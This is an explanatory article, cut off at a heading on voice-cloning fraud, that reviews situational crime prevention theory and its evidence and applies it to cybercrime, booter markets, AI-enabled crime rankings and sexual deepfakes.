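# Situational crime prevention applied to AI misuse

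## What is situational crime prevention, and what is the evidence for it?

Situational crime prevention is a method of reducing crime by changing the settings where crimes happen. Steering locks on cars and baggage checks at airports are typical measures. The English criminologist Ronald V. Clarke developed the method with colleagues at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, in the 1970s and 1980s.

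*Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) sets three conditions for a measure to count as situational. It must aim at a highly specific form of crime. It must work through the "management, design or manipulation of the immediate environment", as systematically and permanently as possible. And it must make the crime more difficult and risky, or less rewarding and less excusable, as judged by a wide range of offenders.

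"Specific" here means much narrower than a legal category. Clarke's example is a study of burglary in a British city by Barry Poyner and Barry Webb. Burglars who wanted cash or jewellery mostly worked on foot in older houses near the centre, while those who wanted televisions and video recorders drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere discreet to park. Better security at the point of entry suited the inner city, but in the suburbs Poyner and Webb looked for ways to make parking places and roads easier to see.

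The definition leaves out the offender's character. Clarke thought criminologists had confused explaining crime with explaining criminals, so he took offenders' motives as given and sought to change the circumstances in which they acted. This approach grew out of Home Office research on rehabilitating young offenders. The results were discouraging, but the researchers noticed that a boy's chance of absconding from a training school, or of reoffending while he lived there, seemed to depend more on how staff ran the school than on his personality or background. If changing how a school was run could prevent absconding, changing other settings might prevent everyday crime.

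### The theory behind it

Clarke and his colleague Derek Cornish called their working model of the offender the rational choice perspective. In this model, offenders pursue ordinary ends such as money, status or excitement, and weigh effort, risk and reward, though often hastily and with poor information. Clarke and Cornish also distinguished the decision to take up, continue or stop a kind of crime, which a person makes over months or years, from the decision to commit a particular offence, which can take minutes. Situational measures are meant to influence decisions of the second kind, for example whether a burglar enters a particular house.

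Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson's 1979 routine activity theory concerns the conditions for a crime rather than the offender's reasoning. A direct-contact predatory crime requires a likely offender and a suitable target to meet where no capable guardian is present. They used the theory to explain why residential burglary rose in the United States during the 1960s, when more homes stood empty in the daytime and televisions had become easier to carry. A guardian can be a person or a device, even one that doesn't work. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* gives the example of dummy cameras, which protect a target as long as offenders believe they are real.

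Cornish added the crime script, a step-by-step account of how a crime is carried out. His script for joyriding has nine scenes, from gathering tools, through entering a car park and choosing a vehicle, to driving away. The attempt can fail at any of them. For example, the car park may be shut, a guard may notice the loiterer, or an immobiliser may stop the engine. The script therefore gives an analyst a list of places to intervene.

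### From twelve techniques to twenty-five

Clarke (1992) listed twelve techniques that increase the effort or risks of a crime or reduce its rewards. Five years later, he and Ross Homel extended the list to sixteen by adding measures that remove excuses. By then, practitioners had turned to tax evasion, drunk driving and theft by employees, offences that otherwise law-abiding people commit and then make excuses for. Cornish and Clarke's 2003 classification has twenty-five techniques, five under each of five strategies. The examples below, one for each technique, come from the chart *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*.

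| To increase the effort | To increase the risks | To reduce the rewards | To reduce provocations | To remove excuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target harden: steering locks | 6. Extend guardianship: going out in a group at night | 11. Conceal targets: off-street parking | 16. Reduce frustrations and stress: efficient queues | 21. Set rules: rental agreements |
| 2. Control access to facilities: entry phones | 7. Assist natural surveillance: street lighting | 12. Remove targets: removable car radios | 17. Avoid disputes: fixed cab fares | 22. Post instructions: "No Parking" signs |
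| 3. Screen exits: electronic merchandise tags | 8. Reduce anonymity: taxi driver IDs | 13. Identify property: cattle branding | 18. Reduce emotional arousal: bans on racial slurs | 23. Alert conscience: roadside speed displays |
| 4. Deflect offenders: street closures | 9. Use place managers: two clerks in a convenience store | 14. Disrupt markets: checks on pawn shops | 19. Neutralise peer pressure: "Idiots drink and drive" | 24. Assist compliance: litter bins |
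| 5. Control tools and weapons: limits on spray paint sales to juveniles | 10. Strengthen formal surveillance: burglar alarms | 15. Deny benefits: ink tags on clothes | 20. Discourage imitation: rapid repair of vandalism | 25. Control drugs and alcohol: breathalysers in pubs |

Each strategy works on a different part of the offender's decision. Increasing the effort a crime takes deters people for whom it was only just worthwhile, and the number of such people varies by offence. It rarely makes the crime impossible. Anti-bandit screens in London post offices cut robberies by an estimated 40 per cent, a figure Clarke calls conservative, although a determined robber could still threaten staff in other ways.

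Risk, in this scheme, means the immediate chance of being caught. Interviews with offenders suggest that they think about this far more than about the sentence they might receive later. Caller-ID removed callers' anonymity by showing their number to the person answering. When New Jersey telephone companies introduced it, obscene and annoying calls fell by about a quarter, even though the penalty for making them had not changed.

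Some measures reduce what an offender gains from a crime without making the crime impossible, such as ink tags that ruin stolen clothes. On the Kirkholt housing estate in northern England, burglaries fell from 526 in the year before a prevention program to 132 three years later. The program included removing coin-fed gas and electricity meters, but because several changes were made together, nobody can say how much this one contributed.

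Provocations affect offenders' moods before they weigh the gains from a crime. Late-night drinkers who fight over taxis may not have planned any violence, and an orderly queue removes the frustration that can lead to fights. Excuses matter because people who think of themselves as honest need a way to believe that what they are doing is not really theft. Clarke counts a moral reminder as situational if it is placed where people decide whether to offend. A sign saying "Shoplifting is stealing" is situational at the entrance to a shop with a theft problem, but on a school noticeboard it is an attempt to improve character.

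An offender's beliefs matter at least as much as the physical facts. Gloria Laycock found that reported burglaries in three small Welsh communities nearly halved after residents marked their property. She credited the publicity, including door-to-door visits by police, because the marking itself had not made burglary more dangerous.

Clarke's book, subtitled "Successful Case Studies", contains twenty-three cases chosen from three or four times as many, so the figures are evidence of what a well-fitted measure can achieve, not of how often measures succeed. Clarke also listed failures. Pickpockets on the London Underground stood near signs warning of theft and watched which pockets passengers patted to check their valuables. After the New York subway bullet-proofed its token booths, some attackers set the booths on fire with gasoline.

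### Can a setting create the motive?

The psychologist Richard Wortley argued, in a series of papers from 1996 onwards, that the theory started too late in the story. Reducing opportunities presupposes someone who already wants to offend, or who is at least wavering. But settings can also produce the wish. Wortley called the features that do so precipitators, and sorted them into four kinds:

- Prompts put the act in mind, as when a shopper sees other people stealing and copies them.
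- Pressures come from other people, such as a manager who tells a bookkeeper to falsify the accounts.
- Permissions weaken moral restraint. "Everyone's on the take" is easier to believe in some workplaces than in others.
- Provocations, among them crowding and noise, cause stress that may come out as aggression.

In Wortley's two-stage model, a precipitator first moves a person towards the crime, and the person then considers costs and benefits. This complicates the older approach, because a conspicuous barrier may block an opportunity but also anger people, so that too much control increases the pressure to offend. This is a practical worry in prisons, which Wortley had worked on.

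In *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, Cornish and Clarke (2003) agreed with Wortley that situations can motivate crime, that practitioners had paid this little systematic attention, and that some measures backfire. They absorbed most of his sixteen precipitator controls into their own list rather than setting them beside it as an equal half. Controls on permissions went largely under "remove excuses", and many of the controls on prompts, pressures and provocations went into a new column, "reduce provocations".

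Their case for giving precipitators the smaller role depends on the type of offender. The "predatory" offender they described has few scruples and has settled on a type of crime before arriving at the scene. An open window affects where this person burgles, but not whether they do. Removing irritations or posting reminders will not change that decision, but a stronger lock may still prevent the burglary. "Mundane" offenders, ordinary people who fiddle their expenses or drive home drunk, are less settled, and appeals to conscience can still influence them. "Provoked" offenders react to a situation they did not seek.

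Cornish and Clarke also argued that every crime requires an opportunity, whereas a person who is ready to offend needs no provocation. One opportunity is enough, but irritants such as crowding usually have to be repeated, in places that people cannot easily leave, before they drive anyone to crime. Even then, the effect depends on the person. Someone whose standing rests on never backing down may feel compelled to respond to a slight that most people would ignore. These arguments reflected a worry that once practitioners began trying to adjust motives, they might drift back to the diffuse programmes of social improvement that Clarke had set out to replace.

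The reply is persuasive for burglary and robbery. As a general ranking, it depends on the premise that predatory offenders cause most of the crime worth preventing, which Cornish and Clarke stated only conditionally. They admitted that they could not estimate how many people are precipitated into offending, or how much crime results. They also acknowledged that one cue may have several effects. A rowdy bar may provoke fights or attract people who enjoy fighting, and only a close study of how the fights start would show which.

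### Displacement, and what happened when Britain changed its gas

The standard objection to situational crime prevention is displacement, meaning that a blocked crime may move to another place, time, target, method or type of offence. The objection is plausible because situational prevention doesn't change the offender's motive. A burglar who still wants money after one house gets new locks might break in next door. Clarke replies that people who want money won't necessarily commit whatever crime is still available to get it. They have to judge the next-best alternative, and may settle for less crime or none if it is too hard or too unpleasant.

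The best-known evidence that removing one method does not simply push people to another concerns suicide. British households once cooked and heated with gas made from coal, which contained carbon monoxide, and suppliers gradually replaced it with natural gas, which contains none. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, reported that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, a drop of 35 per cent, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40 per cent of suicides at the start of that period, or nearly 2,300 deaths a year, and for almost none at the end. The yearly total fell by about 2,000, so if nothing else had changed, most of the people who would have used gas did not turn to another method.

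Clarke's explanation is that gas was in every home, simple to use, painless and highly lethal, and no other method combined all of these. He and Mayhew reasoned that because suicide is about as strongly motivated as any act can be, blocking opportunities should matter at least as much for crime.

The change of gas was not designed as an experiment, so inferring its effect depends partly on assuming that nothing else changed. Kreitman (1976) found in *The coal gas story* that between 1960 and 1971 gas suicides fell in every age and sex group, in step with the gas's carbon monoxide content, but suicides by other methods rose in some groups. In Scotland and the Netherlands, the change seemed to have less effect on total suicides. In *Crime as Opportunity*, a later note on those two cases, Clarke and Mayhew attributed the difference to a rise in suicides by other methods that merely coincided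 with the new gas. They may be right, but national death rates cannot show whether someone who died by another method had switched from gas or would never have used it.

The male suicide rate in England and Wales rose again, from 91 per million in 1975 to 120 in 1990, still below the 1963 rate of 145. Clarke attributed the rise to a separate increase in motivation rather than to delayed displacement. He also noted that a suicidal urge is often a response to a crisis, such as a bereavement, and may pass. That helps explain why so few people switched to another method, but it weakens the comparison with crime, because a thief's need for money may well outlast one failed attempt.

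Evidence is mixed on whether preventing one kind of theft leads thieves to commit another. From 1971 all new cars in England had steering locks. *Situational measures and mechanisms* reproduces London figures in which thefts of new cars fell from 192 in 1969 to 47 in 1973, while thefts of older cars rose from 725 to 871, so the total barely changed. Between 1980 and 1986, West Germany progressively enforced a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, which made a thief without one conspicuous. Motorcycle thefts fell by more than 100,000, while car thefts rose by only a few thousand and bicycle thefts ended the period lower than they began. An old car seems to be a better substitute for a new one than a bicycle is for a motorcycle.

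A measure can also reduce crime beyond the places or targets it covers. Clarke and David Weisburd named this reverse of displacement "diffusion of benefits". Poyner studied a fleet of 80 buses, five of which had cameras, and found that damage fell across the whole fleet, apparently because the children who caused it did not know which buses were watched.

Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers published one of the most comprehensive reviews of displacement and diffusion in 2009. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, they began with more than 200 evaluations of situational projects and found 102 that allowed some check for either effect. Two reviewers independently coded the 574 observations in these studies. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the observations and diffusion in 27 per cent. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare gains with losses, and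 where crime had moved to nearby places, the increase there was generally smaller than the original reduction. René Hesseling's earlier review of 55 studies had similar results. Twenty-two found no displacement, and none found that displacement cancelled the whole gain.

These results are strong evidence against the belief that displacement is inevitable. But they do not show that three-quarters of projects are free of it, because the 26 per cent is a share of observations, not of crimes or projects, and the reviewers recorded only whether the data were "consistent with" displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing therefore offers the numbers as a general guide. About half of the evaluations had no usable check for displacement.

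In 1990, Robert Barr and Ken Pease described a deeper problem, which is that studies can miss displaced crime. Researchers look for it where they can measure it, in adjoining streets and similar offences. If crime scatters more widely or changes form, it adds a little to many totals, and these increases are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Baggage screening helped reduce airline hijackings from about 70 a year to about 15, but some would-be hijackers may have turned to car bombs or kidnapping, and Clarke grants that nobody would necessarily have detected the switch. Widening the search does not help much, because the displaced crimes then make up a smaller share of a larger total.

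Whether a measure displaces crime is also a separate question from how long it keeps working. Thieves in Britain gradually learned to defeat steering locks. Clarke suspected that fitting the locks only to new cars had helped them, because they could keep stealing older cars while they practised and taught beginners. West Germany had required locks on every car in the 1960s. Theft there fell almost at once and was still low when Clarke wrote more than thirty years later.

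## Has it reduced cybercrime?

An offender has to visit a post office, car park or bus to commit a crime there, but online the target can be in another country. An online offender can also repeat one method with almost no extra effort. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) describes a British teenager who ran a website that customers reportedly used to launch 1.7 million attacks. The "place" where an online crime happens also usually belongs to a company, which can change its rules or design for every visitor at once.

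Graeme Newman and Clarke's 2003 book on e-commerce crime, *Superhighway Robbery*, was an early attempt to extend situational prevention to online crime. Two years later the criminologist Majid Yar doubted that routine activity theory could be extended the same way, because it depends on offender and target meeting at a particular place and time. Yar argued that everything online is about equally close to everything else and little happens on a regular schedule, so an analyst cannot say where offender and target will meet. Yar thought that other parts of the theory, such as the value of a target, applied better online.

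Later work has tried to bring "place" back into the analysis. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, define a "cyberplace" by its location, state and function, so that a website, a service or a piece of software can count as one. Analysts could then look for the cyberplaces that attract the most crime, much as police map burglaries. Ife and colleagues also find online counterparts for older principles. Passwords mark out territory as fences do, and forum members who flag illegal posts act as watchful neighbours. This is a reasonable answer to Yar, but the paper proposes a way to do the analysis and doesn't test whether prevention works.

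Tests of the theory have given conflicting results. If software can be a guardian, people who install antivirus programs should suffer fewer attacks. Back and LaPrade (2020), in *Cyber-Situational Crime Prevention and the Breadth of Cybercrimes among Higher Education Institutions*, cite one study that linked protective software to victimisation and three that found no link. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* attributes such conflicts partly to differences between cybercrimes. This fits Clarke's insistence that prevention must target highly specific forms of crime.

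### What researchers have studied

How widely people use situational prevention online depends on whether one counts measures such as firewalls, which make an intruder's work harder even if the people who install them don't know the theory. In a 2019 chapter, Brewer, de Vel-Palumbo and colleagues called situational prevention by far the most commonly deployed form of cybercrime prevention, though they thought it still unclear whether it worked. Ho (2024), in the thesis *Using Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) to Prevent Cybercrimes*, called research on its application sparse. Both can be right, because few researchers have studied firewalls as crime prevention.

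*Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes* (Ho, Ko and Mazerolle, 2022) reviewed 352 articles from computer science, criminal justice and criminology. Most of the research used only a few of the 25 techniques and rarely explained how a technique would reduce the opportunity for a given cybercrime.

Ho and colleagues (2024) did a larger search for *Using Situational Crime Prevention (SCP)-C3 Cycle and Common Inventory of Cybersecurity Controls*, which gives an idea of where the gaps are. They screened 1,788 articles and judged 53 relevant. Of these, 24 concerned removing excuses, 17 increasing risks, four increasing effort and two reducing rewards. Eight techniques had no relevant articles, including disrupting markets, denying benefits and posting instructions. The lack of articles on posting instructions is suspicious, because online warnings are the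 measure that experimenters have tested best. The search used the techniques' names as keywords, so it could easily miss a study of warning banners that didn't contain the phrase "post instructions". The counts probably reflect differences in wording as well as a lack of research.

The main purpose of the 2024 paper was to match the 25 techniques with the security controls in ISO/IEC 27002:2022, an international standard that many organisations follow. Back and LaPrade had already sorted 46 security measures in a similar way, with firewalls under target hardening and encryption under denying benefits. They used the older list of sixteen techniques, partly because earlier researchers had found many of the 2003 additions irrelevant to cybercrime.

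A mapping like this gives engineers and criminologists a common vocabulary. It can also show that an organisation has a dozen ways of increasing effort and none of removing excuses. But it cannot show that any control reduces crime. Encryption belongs under "deny benefits" because it should make stolen data useless to a thief, and putting it there requires no evidence that it reduces theft. Ho and colleagues describe their own illustrations as conceptual, and in his thesis Ho lists robust experiments among the things still needed. The thesis does contain an experiment, but it measured the views of 213 security professionals on using place managers online, not the effect on crime.

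The Netherlands Institute for the Study of Crime and Law Enforcement (NSCR) applied a stricter test in *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021). It included only studies that scored at least three on the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, which requires measuring cybercrime before and after an intervention and having a comparable control group. Only experiments with warning banners qualified. Tests of whether antivirus software detects malware, for example, did not measure whether attackers give up. Studies since 2021 have mostly added to the evidence on warnings and on police action against attack services, and no later review appears to have added another qualifying technique.

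### Warnings

The best-known warning-banner experiments used computers that researchers had set up to be attacked. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) showed a warning to some intruders after they broke in and showed nothing to others. There were 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in the first experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in the second.

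The banner shortened intrusions, but it did not make them less frequent or make intruders leave at once. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, where a threat limits how much someone offends without stopping them. The banner shortened repeat intrusions less on machines with a large bandwidth, perhaps because a fast connection is worth more to an intruder.

*The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) found that a message about surveillance made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first intrusions. The researchers called this "modest support" for restrictive deterrence. According to Back and LaPrade, a 2017 study by Testa and colleagues found that threats of punishment restrained intruders with basic skills but not those who had gained administrator privileges.

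Warnings have had larger effects on people who have not yet entered a site. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues built a decoy website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography and randomly assigned 419 people who were looking for it to one of five conditions (*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography*, 2021). Their wider aim was to find ways to stop people from viewing child sexual abuse images. According to NSCR, deterrent messages halved the number of visits.

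The team has since obtained similar results with other messages and another kind of site. For *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues set up a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The study included 528 men. Sixty per cent of those who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 43 per cent of those who read that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is illegal, and 38 per cent of those who also saw an animation. For *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues compared threats with offers of help. Three-quarters of those who saw no message tried to enter a pornography site, compared with 35 to 47 per cent of those who saw either kind of message.

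Cornish and Clarke's distinction between predatory and mundane offenders may explain the difference between the two sets of experiments. Someone who has just broken into a computer has already decided to offend, whereas someone about to click on a dubious link may still be undecided. However, the pornography experiments recorded only whether people tried to enter a decoy site. Those who turned back may have gone to a real one, so the experiments did not measure how much illegal viewing or sharing the warnings prevented.

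### Attacks for hire

The best evidence on a working criminal market is about denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks to people with no technical skill, often teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Collier and colleagues put a typical price at $10 to $20 a month.

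"Booting the Booters" (2019) measured the market for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. It used decoy machines that record a common type of attack, and the running totals that booters publish to impress customers. It then modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and school holidays, and found five periods when attacks fell well below the expected level, each coinciding with a known event.

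| Event | Date | Estimated change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter market | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over vDOS, a booter | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, a booter, and arrest its alleged administrators | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, and other actions | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
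| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers looked for drops and then matched them to events, so some matches could be coincidence. Differences between countries make this less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, for instance, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but more than doubled in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. Collier and colleagues suspect reprisals, which would be a provocation in Wortley's sense. They found no consistent effect from court cases, since attacks did not visibly change after other sentences.

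The longest effect followed a decision by the owner of a "place", HackForums, to close its booter section after a telephone call with an FBI agent. Payment companies have similar power. When PayPal shut accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS probably still remained profitable.

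Advertising was cheaper than arrests or seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising but levelled off while the adverts ran, whereas attacks on American targets rose faster than before. Growth resumed after August 2018 in Collier and colleagues' own data, although they called the reduction "clear and lasting". *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that later campaigns in other European countries had mixed short-term effects.

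Seized services can return quickly. Three days after the 2018 seizures, one seized service was back among the million most visited websites under a new address, and Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, could still log in with their old account. Vu and colleagues studied a much larger operation, in which police seized 49 domains on 14 December 2022. The domains belonged to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five of the booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized the domains of eleven booters, nine of them for the second time, and all eleven returned, typically within two days.

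Attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the first wave of seizures and recovered within about six weeks. This may overstate the effect, because attacks often dip around Christmas. The second wave made little difference. The revived websites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than the old ones, so many customers had probably been displaced to new booters or other methods. Some people did leave the market. Twenty-three of the booters seized in the first wave never returned, and one former operator advertised for freelance programming work.

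The police also tried to make customers distrust the market. The National Crime Agency set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them that they were breaking the law. These sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest soon faded. On HackForums, Vu and colleagues found much less belief that booters were legal and more fear of arrest. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) offers some support for making a market unreliable. In an online experiment, partly disrupting deliveries made a market less efficient and cut sellers' earnings, but sellers in a real criminal market might find ways around the disruption.

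Seizures have continued. In April 2026 an international operation seized 53 domains and obtained data on more than 3 million accounts, and police began warning the users they could identify (Paganini, 2026, *Operation PowerOFF*). In September the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, four years after seizing another domain connected to it. By then the service claimed to be the longest-running of its kind, and security experts said it had more than 550,000 users (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*).

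Researchers do not appear to have published an evaluation of these later operations. Woollacott (2026), in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, reported that attacks were becoming fewer but more intense, and attributed the fall partly to policing. Vu and colleagues had argued that turning booting from a mass market into a problem of skilled individuals would itself be a success. The 2026 trend is consistent with this shift, but the total number of attacks cannot show whether casual customers gave up, or whether police action was the reason.

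## Which AI-enabled crimes could it prevent?

A situational measure has to fit a particular crime, and "AI-enabled crime" covers anything from a cloned voice on the telephone to an attack with a driverless car. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to rank these threats. Although its aim was not to design prevention measures, participants discussed countermeasures when judging how serious each threat was.

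The ranking came from a two-day workshop in February 2019, which the researchers ran with the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London. Of the 31 delegates, 14 came from universities, ten from government and the police, and seven from companies. They looked up to 15 years ahead and could include acts that were not yet illegal. Working in small groups, they rated each crime on four dimensions:

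- Harm, to victims or to society.
- Criminal profit, meaning how far the offender achieves an aim such as money, terror or a ruined reputation.
- Achievability, or how feasible the crime is with the technology available.
- Defeatability, or how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. Despite the name, a high score means that a crime is difficult to defeat.

Each group arranged the crimes on a grid that had few spaces at the extremes and more in the middle, so delegates could not call everything severe. Caldwell and colleagues then averaged the groups' scores. They give the number of crimes as 18, though their descriptions run to 20. These six ranked highest:

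| Crime | Delegates' assessment |
|---|---|
| Audio or video impersonation | The greatest concern overall, with high scores on all four dimensions |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | Very harmful and achievable, but barriers and traffic restrictions would still work |
| Tailored phishing (messages that imitate a trusted sender to steal information) | Profitable, achievable and hard to stop, with harm only slightly above average |
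| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Harmful, profitable and hard to stop, but attackers would need detailed knowledge or access |
| Large-scale blackmail | Profitable and hard to stop, because victims are reluctant to come forward |
| AI-written fake news | Harmful, achievable and hard to stop, but not very profitable |

Recent reports support the delegates' concern about impersonation. Fortune (2025) reports that Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that voice cloning and live video deepfakes were enabling new kinds of fraud, extortion and identity theft. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of a real person doing or saying something they did not. In 2026, according to ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime*, Europol called fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime. However, much fraud involves no AI.

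The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first with a section on AI. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 4 per cent of all the losses in the report. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and the FBI thought the AI figures might be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes. Victims cannot always tell that a voice or a profile picture was synthetic.

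These reports cannot confirm the whole ranking, because the delegates rated what might happen by the mid-2030s, while the FBI counted what people reported in one year. An internet crime report also would not cover an attack with a car. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little systematic data on how common or severe AI-enabled crimes are.

The workshop had no separate category for sexual deepfakes. Delegates tended to give lower ratings to crimes that severely harm one person at a time, and put AI-assisted stalking near the bottom because they saw no way to do it at scale. Yet in 2019, the year of the workshop, the company Deeptrace Labs reported that about 96 per cent of the deepfakes it had identified online were pornographic (Maras and Logie, 2024). A crime against one person can still become widespread if thousands of offenders use the same cheap app.

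### Choosing what to prevent

Caldwell and colleagues combined the four ratings into one score:

severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second how much damage it would do. The score is the smaller of the two, so a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and damaging.

In an invented example, a fraud scores 1.0 for achievability, 0.5 for defeatability, 0.8 for harm and 0.2 for profit. Achievability and defeatability add up to 1.5, and harm and profit add up to 1.0. Severity is the smaller of the two sums, so it is 1.0. A measure that cuts achievability to 0.7 lowers the first sum to 1.2, but severity stays at 1.0. If achievability falls to 0.2, the first sum and the severity both fall to 0.7.

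The score is therefore a poor guide to whether prevention works, because the weaker measure might stop many frauds without changing the score. The ratings are also relative, with an average of zero on each dimension, so no score would change if every crime became equally harder to commit.

The dimensions overlap with Clarke's strategies, although the paper does not make the connection. Increasing the effort lowers achievability. Increasing the risks affects defeatability, since a crime that is easier to detect is easier to defeat. Reducing the rewards lowers profit, and may lower harm too if a bank recovers a victim's money. Reducing provocations and removing excuses have no counterpart, because the delegates did not rate what motivates people to offend.

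Caldwell and colleagues suggest that the most promising targets are crimes that are very harmful but relatively easy to defeat. Attacks with driverless vehicles fit this description, because the barriers that stop ordinary cars also stop driverless ones. Impersonation is harder to defeat. Delegates doubted that software would continue to detect fakes, and thought that changes in people's behaviour might be the only effective defence.

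But "impersonation" is too broad a category for situational prevention. The delegates' examples included a fake video call from a child to an elderly parent and a fake video of a politician. The fake call usually has to end in a payment, which a bank can delay, while the fake video of a politician can succeed as soon as enough people have watched it. A category that is hard to defeat as a whole may therefore contain specific crimes that are much easier to prevent.

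Few researchers have applied the situational framework directly to AI. In *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention*, Johnson (2024) argues that universities, police and governments have been slow to identify and respond to new crimes, and discusses how to anticipate opportunities for online fraud and crimes involving AI. In *Facing the Future of Crime*, Bowers and Johnson describe "crime harvests", in which offenders exploit a weakness in a new product before anyone fixes it. They want security rules in place before a product launches, but concede that there will rarely be "hard data" on new technologies.

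The preprint *Deepfake Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* describes an empirical test of situational techniques against deepfake misuse. The test evaluated programs that generate and detect deepfakes, using a collection of generated images and videos. Such a test can show whether a detector recognises a fake, but not whether people make fewer deepfakes. NSCR left out tests of antivirus software for the same reason.

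### Sexual deepfakes

In 2018, the discussion site Reddit made one of the first attempts to control sexual deepfakes by banning them. A user called "deepfakes" had written about a face-swapping algorithm built with open-source software, and others had posted fake pornographic videos of celebrities. Another user then released a program that made such videos far easier to create, as DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* recounts. Reddit changed its rules on involuntary pornography and said it would ban forums and users that broke them.

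*Dealing with deepfakes* (Kikerpill, Siibak and Valli, 2021) analysed 582 user comments on Reddit's announcement of new rules. It sorted the comments using a table of measures an online platform can take, adapted from the 25 techniques of situational crime prevention. Users complained that the new rules were sudden and poorly explained, that Reddit enforced its rules inconsistently, and that it acted only after harm had occurred. The paper concluded that enforcement seemed to depend on outside pressure, such as media attention or money.

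If the users were right, the ban was probably a weak case of "set rules", because a rule that a site enforces only when journalists are watching leaves plenty of room for excuses. But the comments are opinions from people who chose to respond, and the study did not measure whether deepfakes became rarer or moved to other sites. Such effects can in principle be measured. *The Great Ban* (2024) examined 16 million comments by 17,000 users to study a different Reddit ban, which affected nearly 2,000 communities, and found both intended and unintended effects.

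Maras and Logie propose a much longer list of measures. They do not organise it by the 25 techniques, but most of it fits:

- App stores and code-hosting sites would require deepfake software to mark everything it produces. If the mark identified the user, it would reduce anonymity.
- Before accepting an upload, platforms would check it against a shared database of marked files and ask for proof that the person shown had consented. This resembles controlling access to a building.
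- Search engines would push deepfake sites and tools down their results, which increases the effort of finding them. According to Maras and Logie, search engines had already done this to sites that publish police mugshots.
- Platforms would have to remove reported images quickly, which denies the offender some of the benefit. They supported a US bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, that gives platforms 48 hours. It became law in 2025.

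Maras and Logie acknowledge that marks work only when the software adds them. Someone using open-source software can leave the mark out, and then the platform has to recognise the fake by its flaws. They cite a 2020 program that detected unnatural blinking with 87.5 per cent accuracy, but note that researchers who publish such flaws often suggest how to fix them. Removing an image also doesn't stop anyone who saved it from posting it again. For these reasons, Maras and Logie want platforms to be legally liable for hosting the images, whichever tool produced them.

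None of these measures depends on the offender's conscience, yet excuses seem to play a large part in this crime. For *Sexualized deepfake abuse* (2025), Flynn and colleagues interviewed ten perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia. According to Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*, many perpetrators said their behaviour was a joke or denied that it did harm, and men in particular pointed to how easy the technology had made it. Science and Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* reports that, of 1,700 members of the public surveyed in England and Wales, about a quarter accepted or felt neutral about creating, viewing, sharing or selling sexual deepfakes without consent.

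Maras and Logie would remove one excuse by making the only legal test whether the person in the image consented. Where prosecutors must prove that someone meant to cause distress, the defendant can claim the image was meant as art or flattery. But changing the law may not be enough. Some Australian laws already don't require proof of that intent, and the perpetrators Flynn and colleagues interviewed in Australia still made excuses.

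Many of these perpetrators resemble Cornish and Clarke's "mundane" offenders, so warnings like those Prichard and colleagues tested may influence them. A warning could appear when someone searches for an app that "undresses" photographs. Search engines or app stores would probably have to display it, because some developers openly advertise that their apps can show anybody naked.

### Fraud with a cloned voice

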